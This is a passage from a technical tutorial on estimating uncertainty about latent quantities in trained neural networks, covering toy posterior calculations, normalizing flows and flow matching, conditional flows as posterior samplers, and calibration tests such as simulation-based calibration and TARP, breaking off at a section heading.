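# Calibrated Posterior Sampling over Latent Quantities in Trained Neural Networks

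## What is uncertain inside a trained network

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, using many numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, which then stay fixed. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them according to its weights, usually applies a simple non-linear step such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the result on. The list of numbers that a layer computes for one input is called an activation. The engineers who train a language model choose the text it receives and how to score the words it outputs, but they don't choose what the activations mean. Training adjusts the weights to improve the score, and the resulting activations come with no labels or table of normal values. Anyone interpreting the network has to work out from samples which activations are usual, which inputs could have caused a given one, and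 what it is evidence for.

In a transformer, the design behind current language models, text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a vector called its embedding. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Layers take from it and add to it by linear maps, so rotating the whole space and adjusting the weight matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason for a single coordinate to mean anything by itself. For *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected a billion of these vectors from the middle layer of a small Llama language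 model. Each vector held 2,048 numbers, compared with 4,096 in a larger Llama model.

### Some probability

A random variable is a quantity that can take different values with certain probabilities, such as the number rolled on a die or the height of the next person through a door. For the die, we can list the probability of each number. Height is continuous, so any exact height has probability zero, and we use a density instead, which is probability per unit of length (or of volume, for vectors). If the density at 175 cm is 0.05 per centimetre, the chance of a height between 174.9 and 175.1 cm is about 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. The same density is 5 per metre, so a density's value depends on the units and can exceed 1.

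A prior is a distribution over an unknown before one sees any evidence about it, and a posterior is the distribution afterwards. Suppose a bag holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and somebody draws one without looking. The prior probability that it is the two-headed coin is 1/2. They flip it and it lands heads, which the two-headed coin always does and the fair coin does half the time, so the posterior probability is 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3. A second head would raise it to 4/5.

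Sampling from a distribution means producing values about as often as their probabilities dictate. For example, a sampler for the posterior after one head would return "two-headed" about two times in three. For vectors with thousands of entries, samples are often all we can get, because we can't write out a table of probabilities. We can still draw a few hundred samples and look at what they have in common.

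### Where chance enters a deterministic machine

Nothing inside a trained network seems uncertain, because the weights are fixed and the same input gives the same activation every time. The output can be deterministic too. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the probability of particular tokens, even though its models always return the highest-scoring token.

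That probability comes entirely from the inputs. Wu and Hilton specified a distribution over prompts, such as strings of random hexadecimal characters or random English words, and asked how often a prompt drawn from it leads to a given token. The network is a deterministic function, but because its input is random, its activations and output are random too.

Uncertainty also arises because an observer who knows an activation may still be unable to tell which input produced it. A minimal example is a single unit with two inputs, h = max(0, x1 + x2), where x1 and x2 are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

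Suppose the output is 1. Then x1 + x2 = 1, and the compatible inputs form a line that contains (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (−3, 4). These inputs are far from equally plausible. The density of a pair is proportional to exp(−(x1² + x2²)/2), and substituting x2 = 1 − x1 turns the exponent into −(x1 − 1/2)² − 1/4. Given the output, x1 therefore follows another bell curve, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/2. Observing the output moves the mean of x1 from 0 to 0.5 and reduces its standard deviation from 1 to 0.71, but it does not determine x1.

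Now suppose the output is 0. Every pair with x1 + x2 ≤ 0 fits, which is half of all inputs. The posterior density of x1 is 2φ(x1)Φ(−x1), where φ is the standard normal density, Φ(−x1) is the probability that x2 ≤ −x1, and the factor 2 makes the density integrate to one. The density is slightly skewed to the left, with mean −1/√π, about −0.56, and standard deviation 0.83. The difference x1 − x2 is lost in both cases, and when the output is 0, the size of the sum is lost too.

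The answer also depends on the prior. If x1 instead has a standard deviation of 10 and x2 has one of 0.1, an output of 1 from the same unit puts x1 within about 0.1 of 1. Any claim about what can be inferred from an activation assumes some distribution of inputs, even if that assumption is unstated.

Image classifiers do the same thing on a large scale. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, start from the observation that many images share one internal representation, namely all those that differ only in properties to which the network is invariant. Reconstructing "the" image from an activation is then the wrong task. They sample from the images that are both compatible with the activation and likely under the training data, which excludes the dreamlike textures and adversarial patterns that also happen to fit. (Their sampler is a normalizing flow, an invertible network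 that turns simple noise into data.)

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard decoder-only transformer two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. The proof treats the squared distance between the two prompts' activations as a function of the weights. With the usual smooth components this function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. It is not zero everywhere, because at least one setting of the weights separates the prompts. Random initialization misses the measure-zero set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move the weights onto it. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collision in any model they tested. The closest pair in the first layer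 of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart, against a collision threshold of 0.000001. The complete last-token vector, at full precision, therefore identifies the prompt, so no information about it is lost. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that recovery has a single correct answer and that the difficulty is computing it.

In practice, the theorem still leaves a good deal uncertain. The activation at a token in the middle of a text depends only on the text up to that token, so the text after it remains uncertain. Many methods also look at only one unit or one attention head (a component that copies information between tokens), while the theorem concerns the whole vector. Rounding can also erase small differences between activations. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits,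 but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues saw none when they rounded the weights to 4 bits. These results are consistent because rounding the weights gives a slightly different network with continuous activations, whereas rounding the activations merges neighbouring values.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) made the same point earlier about mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. In deterministic networks with strictly increasing non-linear steps, the mutual information between input and activation is infinite if the input is continuous, and a constant that doesn't depend on the weights if the input is discrete, because arbitrarily fine variations in the activation can carry information. Even when the mutual information is infinite, the activation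 can leave much of the input uncertain. The output of the max(0, x1 + x2) unit gives the sum exactly whenever the sum is positive, but x1 still has a standard deviation of 0.71 given that sum. Goldfeld and colleagues got a meaningful quantity by adding noise to the network, which amounts to choosing a resolution.

*InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) sets the resolution explicitly by defining what an activation encodes as its preimage within a tolerance ε, the set of inputs whose activations lie within that distance of it. One test case is a small transformer that counts how often a letter occurs in a string. At one point in the network, strings with three and with four occurrences lie about equally close to the activation of a string with three. After the next component, only strings with three remain within the tolerance. One layer later, the activation still encodes the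 count but hardly encodes the letter, so a string with three g's and one with three c's give almost the same vector. An exact inversion would still return the g's, but it would not show that later layers have little information for telling them from c's.

The remaining uncertainty comes from the observer's ignorance. Even an observer who can read every activation has only a finite sample of them, and usually a much smaller sample with labels such as "this sentence is sarcastic".

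### Four things to estimate

Here h is an activation, x is an input and c is a concept. Research on hidden quantities has four main targets, and the toy unit gives a value for each.

The distribution p(h) describes which activations occur, and how often, when inputs come from a stated source. Luo and colleagues fitted a model to p(h) using their billion vectors, and *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) does the same for networks that read protein sequences. For the unit, half of the probability is at exactly zero and the rest follows the right half of a bell curve with variance 2. Even in this small case, no ordinary density can describe the lump of probability at zero.

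The two calculations above give the posterior p(x|h) over inputs, which is a bell curve along a line when h = 1 and a bell curve restricted to a half-plane when h = 0.

The posterior p(c|h) over concepts gives the probability that a description c of the input holds, given the activation h. If c is "x1 is positive", this probability is 76% when h = 1 and 25% when h = 0. With a sampler for p(x|h) and a way to check the concept on each input, one could estimate p(c|h) as the fraction of sampled inputs for which c holds. Researchers more often use labelled examples to train a probe, a small model that predicts the concept directly from the activation. This takes far less computation, but gaps and mistakes in the labels carry over into the probe's predictions.

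The last target is a single number, the probability of a rare output. Wu and Hilton define it as the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, where x comes from a specified input distribution, M is the model and C is any yes-or-no property of the output. Their target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model 65,536 times, so plain counting would usually return zero. Counting fails in the same way for the unit, where the probability that h exceeds 8 is about 8 in a billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) restates the event as the final activation landing in the region where the target token outscores every other. A rare-output probability therefore depends on the far tail of p(h), where few samples fall.

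The weights of a trained network are known, so the uncertainty here is about what the network computes and what information it uses. Bayesian deep learning usually studies a posterior over the weights given the training data, which instead describes which other networks would have fitted those data about as well.

### What more data removes

Suppose a researcher does not know the unit's formula and records x1 each time the output is close to 1. The standard error of the average of x1 is about 0.16 after 20 records and 0.016 after 2,000. This uncertainty about the distribution comes from lack of knowledge and is usually called epistemic. The standard deviation of x1 itself stays at 0.71 however many records the researcher collects. That spread comes from randomness in the data and is usually called aleatoric uncertainty.

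A single probability doesn't show whether uncertainty comes from a fuzzy category or from too few examples. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with olives. About 60% of people agree that an olive is a fruit, and asking more people would not settle the question, because the category is fuzzy. Someone who has been shown one olive in a martini glass and told it is a "blicket" may also be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket, but only because they have seen too few examples. The paper's probe reports a probability and a separate score for how much evidence it has. It gave "fruit" 57% with a score of 2.3 and "blicket" 91% with a score of only 0.49, so the more extreme probability was based on less evidence.

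Whether data can remove an uncertainty depends on what is measured and which model is used, so this is a weak way to define the two kinds, although many authors use it. Suppose we add a second unit, max(0, x1 − x2), and it gives 0.4 while the original unit gives 1. Then x1 must be 0.7 and x2 must be 0.3, so one measurement of a different sort has removed the "irreducible" spread of 0.71. *JUCAL* (2026) makes this point about extra features in general, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) calls aleatoric uncertainty irreducible only within a chosen modelling framework. Similarly, if a concept bends through activation space and the probe can only draw a straight boundary, more labels will not remove the remaining errors, but a better probe would. *Position* (2025) describes one school that counts such errors as aleatoric and another that does not.

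The definition also fails in the other direction. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example. A hidden fair coin J determines the label at location 1, but all the training data come from location 0, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to J. An observer is completely uncertain about the label at location 1, purely from ignorance. More training data would not reduce this uncertainty, though a single label from location 1 would remove it. A probe whose labelled activations all come from English news may have the same problem when applied to source code.

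Young's remedy is to specify which data one may collect before calling any uncertainty reducible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reaches nearly the same conclusion from decision theory, and adds that in practice one can usually only approximate how much uncertainty new data would remove. Specifying the data first seems right for hidden quantities, because uncertainty that remains after collecting more of the same activations may disappear with more labels or with data from another layer.

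Whatever its source, a stated uncertainty is calibrated when its probabilities match how often things happen. When the unit outputs 1, the posterior gives an 80% probability that x1 is between −0.41 and 1.41, so x1 should fall in that range 80% of the times the unit outputs 1.

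## Invertible networks and normalizing flows

A few lines of algebra gave the whole posterior for the toy unit. Nobody can do that algebra for a network with thousands of hidden numbers, so researchers fit a distribution to samples instead. Ideally, they can compute its density at any point and draw new samples from it. A normalizing flow makes both possible with a single invertible network f. The network maps each data point h to a vector z = f(h), and training makes these vectors look like draws from a simple base distribution, usually a standard normal in every coordinate. Applying the inverse of f to draws from the base distribution produces new data points.

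### The change-of-variables formula

Take one dimension first, and suppose that f is smooth and increasing. Values between h and h + dh, for a tiny dh, land between f(h) and f(h) + f′(h)·dh. Both intervals must hold the same probability, because f only moves points around. Probability is density times length, so

p(h)·dh = p_base(f(h))·f′(h)·dh

and dividing by dh gives p(h) = p_base(f(h))·f′(h). A decreasing f flips the interval, so the general formula uses |f′(h)|. The earlier conversion of a height density from 5 per metre to 0.05 per centimetre is the simplest case, with f(h) = h/100 and derivative 1/100.

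If f is nonlinear, the factor varies with h. For example, if f(h) = ln h for positive h and the base is a standard normal, the points h = 2 and h = 0.5 map to 0.69 and −0.69, where the base density is 0.314 in both cases. But the derivative 1/h is 0.5 at the first point and 2 at the second, so the densities of h at those points are 0.157 and 0.627.

In D dimensions the Jacobian matrix, a D × D table of the derivatives of every output with respect to every input, replaces f′. Close to h, f behaves almost like this matrix. A tiny cube around h becomes a tiny slanted box, and the box's volume is |det df/dh| times the cube's. Cube and box hold the same probability, so, after taking logarithms,

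log p(h) = log p_base(f(h)) + log |det df/dh|.

The determinant measures how much f expands or shrinks volume around h. It does not measure changes of shape, so a map that doubles one coordinate and halves another has determinant 1 and leaves the density unchanged. If f consists of several invertible layers, their log-determinants add up. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, base flow design on this property because it lets one build a complicated map from simple layers.

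Training adjusts the weights of f to maximize the average of log p(h) over the data. The first term of the formula is largest when f maps every data point to zero, where the base density is highest. But mapping every point there would shrink all volume to nothing and send the log-determinant to minus infinity, so the best f balances the two terms.

Computing the determinant of an arbitrary D × D matrix takes on the order of D³ operations, or roughly 9 billion for the 2,048-dimensional activations of a small Llama model. A flow would have to repeat this for every data point at each of its layers. Coupling and autoregressive flows avoid this by making the Jacobian triangular, with only zeros above the diagonal, so its determinant is the product of its D diagonal entries.

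### Coupling layers

A coupling layer splits the vector into two parts. The first part passes through unchanged. A neural network also reads it and outputs a shift t and a log-scale s for the second part:

z1 = h1, z2 = (h2 − t(h1))·exp(−s(h1)).

At the point h = (1, 2), the log-scale s = 0.5·h1 is 0.5 and the shift t = h1 is 1, so z2 = (2 − 1)·e^−0.5 = 0.607 and z = (1, 0.607). With a standard normal base, the log-density of z is −ln(2π) − (1² + 0.607²)/2 = −1.838 − 0.684 = −2.522. The Jacobian has 1 and e^−0.5 on its diagonal, so its log-determinant is −0.5. The log-density of h is therefore −2.522 − 0.5 = −3.02.

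Inverting the layer starts from z = (1, 0.607). The first coordinate is still 1, so the network again gives a log-scale of 0.5 and a shift of 1, and h2 = 1 + 0.607·e^0.5 = 2. The inverse runs s and t in their ordinary direction, so they can be any neural network, as *A Method to Model Conditional Distributions with Normalizing Flows* (2019) notes.

A separate calculation confirms the density. Under this layer, h1 is standard normal, and given h1, h2 is normal with mean h1 and standard deviation e^(0.5·h1). At our point these two densities are 0.242 and 0.201, and their product is 0.0487, whose logarithm is again −3.02.

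One such layer is limited because it leaves h1 unchanged and can only give h2 a normal distribution for each value of h1. Coupling flows therefore stack many layers and change which coordinates stay fixed. *Distilling Importance Sampling for Likelihood Free Inference* (2019) describes Real NVP, a widely used coupling flow in which each layer copies about half of the coordinates and a permutation reorders all the coordinates before the next layer. Other flows put rotations between the layers, or replace the scale and shift with a more flexible increasing curve. *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows* (2024) argues that such curves reach the same distributions with fewer layers. Evaluating a density or drawing a sample takes one pass through each layer.

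### Autoregressive flows

An autoregressive flow gives every coordinate its own shift and scale, computed from all the coordinates before it:

z_i = (h_i − t_i(h_1, …, h_{i−1})) / σ_i(h_1, …, h_{i−1}).

*Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026) describes this as the limiting case of a coupling flow, with a split at every coordinate. The Jacobian is again triangular, and its log-determinant is −∑ᵢ log σᵢ.

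When we evaluate a density, we already have all of h, so a network with its connections from later coordinates masked out can compute every shift and scale in one pass. Drawing a sample takes D passes because we must compute each coordinate of h before we can compute the shift of the next. If we instead compute the shifts from earlier z's, sampling takes one pass and evaluating the density of a new point takes D. *Testing the boundaries* (2022) recommends choosing between the two forms by whether one mainly needs samples or densities.

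Papamakarios and colleagues use the same structure to prove that flows can represent almost any smooth distribution. They replace h_1 with the probability of a value at or below it, then h_2 with the corresponding probability given h_1, and so on to the last coordinate. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and a second map of the same kind turns them into normal draws. The proof needs a density above zero everywhere, and it shows only that a suitable flow exists, not that training will find it. It also assumes flexible curves, and in 2019 they did not know whether stacks of plain scale-and-shift layers are enough. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof that they are enough if the order of the coordinates changes between layers.

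Chen and colleagues build on TARFlow, a 2024 design that brought autoregressive flows back into image generation. TARFlow cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. A transformer uses the earlier tokens to compute a shift and a scale for every number in the next one, and the token order reverses from block to block. Sampling then takes one step per token in each block instead of one per number. *NF-VLA* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of flow to robot control. Each sample is a plan of ten movements with seven numbers each. The model has six blocks that each need 9 sequential steps, so sampling takes 54 steps, compared with 414 if it went number by number.

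The coordinates of an activation, unlike movements, have no natural order, so anyone who applies such a flow to the residual stream has to choose the order and the division into tokens more or less arbitrarily.

### Continuous flows and flow matching

A continuous flow replaces the stack of layers with motion over time. A neural network v(x, t) gives the velocity of a point at position x and time t. A sample starts as base noise at time 0 and follows the velocity until time 1, when it should look like data. If the velocity field is sufficiently smooth, paths never merge, so the motion is always reversible and v needs no special structure.

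Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, derive the density from the ordinary change of variables. In a short time Δt, a point moves from x to x + Δt·v. The determinant of this step is about 1 + Δt·div v, where the divergence div v is the sum of the derivatives ∂v_i/∂x_i. The log-density at the moving point therefore falls by Δt·div v, and adding up all the steps gives

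log p(x(1)) = log p_base(x(0)) − ∫ div v(x(t), t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

As a check, let v = x·ln 2 in one dimension. Every point doubles its distance from zero in one unit of time, and the divergence is ln 2 throughout. The log-density falls by ln 2, so the density halves, as it should when the same probability spreads over twice the length.

To find the density of a given h, one follows the motion from h back to time 0 and integrates the divergence along the way. Computing the divergence exactly takes D derivative passes at every step. A faster method multiplies the derivative matrix by a random vector and takes the dot product of the result with the same vector. This estimate is correct on average but noisy.

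The table compares the computation needed for a single activation of 2,048 numbers. The counts are simple arithmetic, assuming eight blocks for the coupling and autoregressive flows and 50 time steps for the continuous flow.

| Design | Density at a given point | One sample |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling flow | 8 passes | 8 passes |
| Autoregressive flow, number by number | 8 passes | about 16,000 passes |
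| Autoregressive flow, 32 tokens of 64 numbers | 8 passes | about 250 passes |
| Continuous flow | 50 steps, each with 2,048 derivative passes (or 1 for a noisy estimate) | 50 passes |

*Flow-Based Surrogates for High-Dimensional Likelihoods in Experimental Neutrino Physics* (2026) rules out continuous flows for this reason, since its application evaluates densities repeatedly.

Researchers first trained continuous flows by maximum likelihood, which requires solving the flow's differential equation at every training step. Flow matching avoids solving it during training. Each training step samples a noise vector x0, a data point x1 and a time t between 0 and 1, then computes the point x_t = (1 − t)·x0 + t·x1 on the straight line between x0 and x1. The model v(x_t, t) learns to predict the velocity along that line, x1 − x0, with squared error as the loss.

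Many lines cross at any one point, each with a different velocity, and the prediction that minimizes squared error is their average. Suppose the data are −1 and +1 with equal probability and the noise is standard normal. A point at 0.25 at time 0.5 either started at −0.5 and is moving toward +1 with velocity 1.5, or started at 1.5 and is moving toward −1 with velocity −2.5. A noise value of −0.5 is more likely than 1.5, so the first case has probability 0.73, and the average velocity is about 0.42.

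Following this average works because the flow of probability through a point is the density there times the average velocity. Points moving at the average velocity carry as much probability through each place as the original lines did, so the density evolves the same way. Lai and colleagues prove this for general paths. The loss controls errors in v, but the density depends on the derivatives of v. A small error that oscillates quickly across space barely affects the loss but can change the divergence a lot, so good samples don't guarantee good densities.

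### Conditional flows as posterior samplers

So far the flow has described p(h). To get a posterior we let the map depend on something observed. A conditional flow has the form z = f(x; c), where x is the unknown and c is the observation, and its log-density is

log q(x|c) = log p_base(f(x; c)) + log |det ∂f(x; c)/∂x|.

The Jacobian is taken with respect to x only, so the network that takes c as input doesn't have to be invertible. In Deng and colleagues' robot controller, c comes from a vision-language model that processes camera images and a written instruction, together with the robot's position. Posterior samples are generated by holding c fixed, drawing z from the base distribution and running the flow backwards.

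The training loss is the negative conditional log-likelihood, the average of −log q(x|c) over pairs of x and c. With a standard normal base and an x of n numbers, each pair contributes

½|z|² − log |det ∂f/∂x| + (n/2)·ln(2π).

Training therefore requires only pairs, not knowledge of the true posterior. The average loss is the entropy of the true posterior, which no model can reduce, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true posterior to the flow's, both averaged over c. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough flow, minimizing the loss recovers the true posterior.

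Pairs are easy to make for a trained network by running it on many inputs and saving each input with its activation. The distribution of those inputs becomes the prior. Rombach, Esser and Ommer trained their image sampler this way.

When the toy unit's output h is positive, the posterior of x1 is normal with mean h/2 and standard deviation 0.71. A conditional flow with shift h/2 and scale 0.71 reproduces this posterior exactly. For example, when h = 1, a base draw of 1.2 gives x1 = 0.5 + 0.71·1.2 = 1.35. This flow has an average loss of 1.07. Keeping the mean correct but halving the standard deviation raises the loss to 1.88, while doubling the standard deviation raises it to 1.39, so the loss penalizes overconfidence more. When h = 0, the posterior is skewed, and the flow needs a more flexible transformation than a shift and scale.

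### Exact densities, bounds and samples

An invertible network also needs a base distribution and a computable determinant to be a normalizing flow. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that transformers almost surely keep prompts distinct, but prompts are discrete, so there is no volume to track and no determinant. Even when an invertible map is smooth, its determinant can be hard to compute. A residual layer h + v(h) is invertible whenever v shrinks all distances by at least some fixed proportion, but its log-determinant is an infinite series, which Lai and colleagues estimate with the same random-vector trick used for the divergence.

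The model's density is then exact, but the model may still describe the data badly. In high dimensions, even a well-fitted density can be misleading.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data and generates samples by doing so in many small steps. Its training usually optimizes a weighted lower bound on the log-density, so it most directly provides a bound. But Lai and colleagues treat diffusion and flow matching from Gaussian noise as essentially the same model. A trained diffusion model therefore also defines a velocity field, and integrating its divergence gives a density, up to errors from the time steps and any random estimate. The Generative Latent Prior, Luo and colleagues' model of a billion activations, belongs to this family.

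Some generators provide only samples, not densities. Flow maps, for example, jump from noise to data in one or a few steps, but Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Normalizing Flow Maps* that the usual versions are not invertible and have no tractable Jacobian determinant. They propose using invertible layers to restore exact densities, and test this on small images and peptide molecules.

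### Where invertibility becomes a problem

A flow has as many outputs as inputs, so a flow over 2,048-number activations needs 2,048 base numbers, even if the activations vary in far fewer directions. It also can't use ordinary layers that widen or narrow the vector. *Flowification* (Máté, Golling and colleagues, 2022) relaxes this restriction by giving ordinary layers a random inverse. If a layer drops coordinates, a second distribution models the missing ones and the layer's contribution to the log-density stays exact, but if it adds coordinates, the method gives only a lower bound on it.

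Data in separate clusters cause a different difficulty, because a continuous map can't split a connected space into separate pieces. In the example with data only at −1 and +1, a point that starts at 0 stays there, because by symmetry its velocity is always 0. A flow can leave very little probability between the clusters, but only by greatly stretching the space there. To leave 0.1% of the probability in a gap of width 2, a one-dimensional flow has to stretch the middle of a standard normal by a factor of about 800.

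Data on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it have no density in that space. The toy unit is a simple example, since it puts probability 1/2 exactly at zero. A flow can keep raising its likelihood by concentrating that probability more and more tightly around zero, so training has no best solution. Adding a little noise to the data fixes this in principle. The density at zero is then about 20 for noise with standard deviation 0.01, and about 200 for 0.001. The posterior over both inputs of the unit has the same problem, because given an output of 1 it lies on a line. This is why the conditional flow above modelled x1 alone.

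TARFlow and its successors train on noisy data for this reason. Chen and colleagues found that too little noise made training unstable and too much made images blurry. As Ruscio and colleagues stress, the densities of models trained this way are exact only for the noisy data. To get clean samples, these models usually replace each noisy sample with the estimated average of the clean points it could have come from. Averages vary less than the points themselves, so a posterior sampler that does this will tend to be overconfident. If a normally distributed quantity has the same standard deviation as the noise, its cleaned samples have a standard deviation 29% too small. The effect is negligible when the noise is much smaller than the true spread.

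A mathematically invertible map may not be invertible in floating-point arithmetic. Suppose a coupling layer has a shift of 1 and a log-scale of −20, so that its inverse computes h2 = 1 + z2·e^−20. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven digits, so z2 = 1 and z2 = 2 both give exactly h2 = 1, and z2 can't be recovered. The formula still returns a log-determinant of 20, which doesn't reflect the lost information. Deng and colleagues keep every scale in a block between about 0.03 and 4.6 to stabilize training, which also rules out any single step this extreme.

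## What it means for a posterior sampler to be calibrated

A conditional flow returns posterior samples for every observation, even when it is poorly trained. The calibration of those samples can depend on whether we measure it across all observations or for a single one.

Let x be the unknown, h the observation and q(x|h) the distribution that the sampler draws from. Let R(h) be a region that holds 80% of the probability of q(x|h). A sampler is calibrated on average if x lies in R(h) for 80% of the pairs (x, h) drawn from their joint distribution, and likewise at every other level. It is calibrated for one observation h if x lies in R(h) for 80% of the pairs with that h. Sharpness is how narrow q(x|h) is, and one can measure it without knowing the true x.

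*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) proves that q is the true posterior if its coverage is correct for every observation and for regions of every size around every point, a much stronger condition than average calibration.

### A sampler that ignores its observation

For the toy unit h = max(0, x1 + x2), a sampler that ignores h and draws x1 from its prior, a standard normal, is perfectly calibrated on average. Its 80% region always runs from −1.28 to 1.28, and x1 falls in that region 80% of the time because that is its true distribution.

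Coverage varies with the unit's output, from 80% at 0 to 86% at 1, 65% at 2 and 38% at 3. The sampler is also less sharp than it could be. Its 80% region is 2.56 wide, while the exact posterior's is only 1.81 wide for a positive output.

*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) discusses this case and recommends reporting the expected information gain alongside coverage. This is the average of log p(x|h) − log p(x), which measures how much more probable the true value x is under the posterior than under the prior. With the sampler's q in place of p(x|h), the sampler that returns the prior scores zero. The exact posterior for the unit scores 0.27 in natural-log units.

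### Why log-likelihood rewards both properties

Suppose a sampler states a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the true values lie at an average squared distance v from the stated mean. Its average loss, the negative log-likelihood, is

ln s + v/(2s²) + 0.92.

The first term falls as s shrinks, so it favors sharpness. The second grows when the true values lie further from the mean than s implies, so it penalizes overconfidence. The loss is lowest at s² = v, where the stated spread equals the actual error. Its value there is ln √v + 1.42, which can be lowered further only by using more of the information in h to reduce v.

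A score is proper if the true distribution optimizes it on average. For positive outputs of the unit, the exact posterior has a loss of 1.07, and the prior, which ignores the output, has a loss of 1.42. The earlier flow with half the correct standard deviation has a loss of 1.88, so it does worse than the prior.

Glüsenkamp (2020), in *Unifying supervised learning and VAEs*, observed both effects while training conditional flows to locate simulated neutrino interactions. Coverage was already good after the initial rapid fall in the loss. During the long, slow phase that followed, the regions seemed to shrink while coverage stayed good.

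Calibration has to be tested separately because a low loss doesn't establish it. The lowest possible loss is usually unknown, so a loss of 1.42 could come from a perfect sampler or a useless one. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2025), in *Multivariate Latent Recalibration for Conditional Normalizing Flows*, add that models trained on a proper score can still be miscalibrated, particularly when data are limited or the model has the wrong form.

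### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Draw a true value x from the prior.
2. Draw an observation h given x.
3. Draw L samples from q(x|h).
4. Pick a one-dimensional quantity, such as one coordinate of x, and count the samples in which it is lower than in the true value. This count is the rank.
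5. Repeat for many pairs and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If q is the true posterior, the true value and the L samples are L + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so every rank from 0 to L is equally likely and the histogram is flat. (Successive samples from a Markov chain are correlated and need thinning first. A flow's samples are independent.)

The shape of the histogram shows what is wrong. If a normal posterior's standard deviation is 20% too small, a ten-bin histogram has about 15% of the ranks in each outer bin and 8% in each of the two middle bins, which gives a U shape. Posteriors that are too wide give a hump. If the samples are generally too low, the true values get high ranks and the histogram slopes upward.

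Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 repetitions per bin when computation is scarce. Reliable results typically require 1,000 to 10,000 simulations, according to the practical guide *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025).

The prior-returning sampler gives a flat histogram for every coordinate, but the method can still detect it if the ranked quantity depends on h as well as on x. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) made this point in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, correcting several papers that had concluded detection was impossible. They recommend ranking by the likelihood of the observation given x. For a positive output of the toy unit, this ranks x1 by its closeness to h, because x2 has to make up the difference and small values of x2 are more likely. True values tend to lie closer to h than draws from the prior do, so their ranks cluster at the high end.

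Modrák and colleagues also distinguish simulation-based calibration from an older check, which averages the posteriors over many observations and compares the result with the prior. Suppose we observe the sum x1 + x2, for which the posterior mean of x1 is half the sum, and a bug flips the sign of that mean. The posteriors still average to the standard normal prior, so the sampler passes the older check. But the true x1 ranks near the top or bottom of the posterior samples whenever the sum is far from zero, so the sampler fails simulation-based calibration.

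### Coverage of regions

Ranking one coordinate at a time can miss errors in how the coordinates vary together. Expected coverage of highest-density regions is computed for x as a whole. For each pair, one draws samples from q(x|h) and records the fraction with a higher density under q(x|h) than the true value. That fraction is the level of the smallest highest-density region that contains the true value. The coverage at 90% is the share of pairs whose fraction is at most 0.9.

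Checking the coverage of highest-density regions requires a density, which some samplers can't provide. The check can also miss a bias. A highest-density region of a normal posterior extends equally far on both sides of the mean, so a true value counts the same on either side, even if all the true values fall on one side. Lemos and colleagues constructed a sampler whose bias changes with the true value so that it passes this test perfectly.

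Their own method, TARP (Tests of Accuracy with Random Points), needs only samples and a measure of distance:

1. For each pair, choose a reference point r in the space of x.
2. Draw samples from q(x|h) and record the fraction that lie closer to r than the true value does.
3. For each level, compare the share of pairs whose fraction is below that level with the level itself.

The regions are now balls around r, and a ball off to one side reveals the bias. The proof that correct coverage implies a correct posterior requires the coverage to be correct for every rule that chooses r from h. Lemos and colleagues showed why the dependence on h matters in an experiment with a standard normal prior, 50 measurements with a noise of 0.1, and 500 simulations. The sampler that returns the prior passed the highest-density test, and it passed TARP when r was independent of the measurements. It failed TARP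 when r was the first measurement plus a random number between 0 and 1. This agrees with Modrák and colleagues, since TARP is in effect simulation-based calibration with the distance to r as the ranked quantity.

The test also worked on 256-pixel images of galaxies distorted by gravity, where 500 simulations with 1,000 samples each were enough to detect a subtly biased diffusion sampler. *Inverse Problems Conditioned on Observation Ensembles* (2026) condenses the TARP curve into one score, the average absolute gap between coverage and level. How informative a score near zero is depends on r, because the prior-returning sampler would also score near zero if r ignored h.

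### The chi-squared test and the effect of dimension

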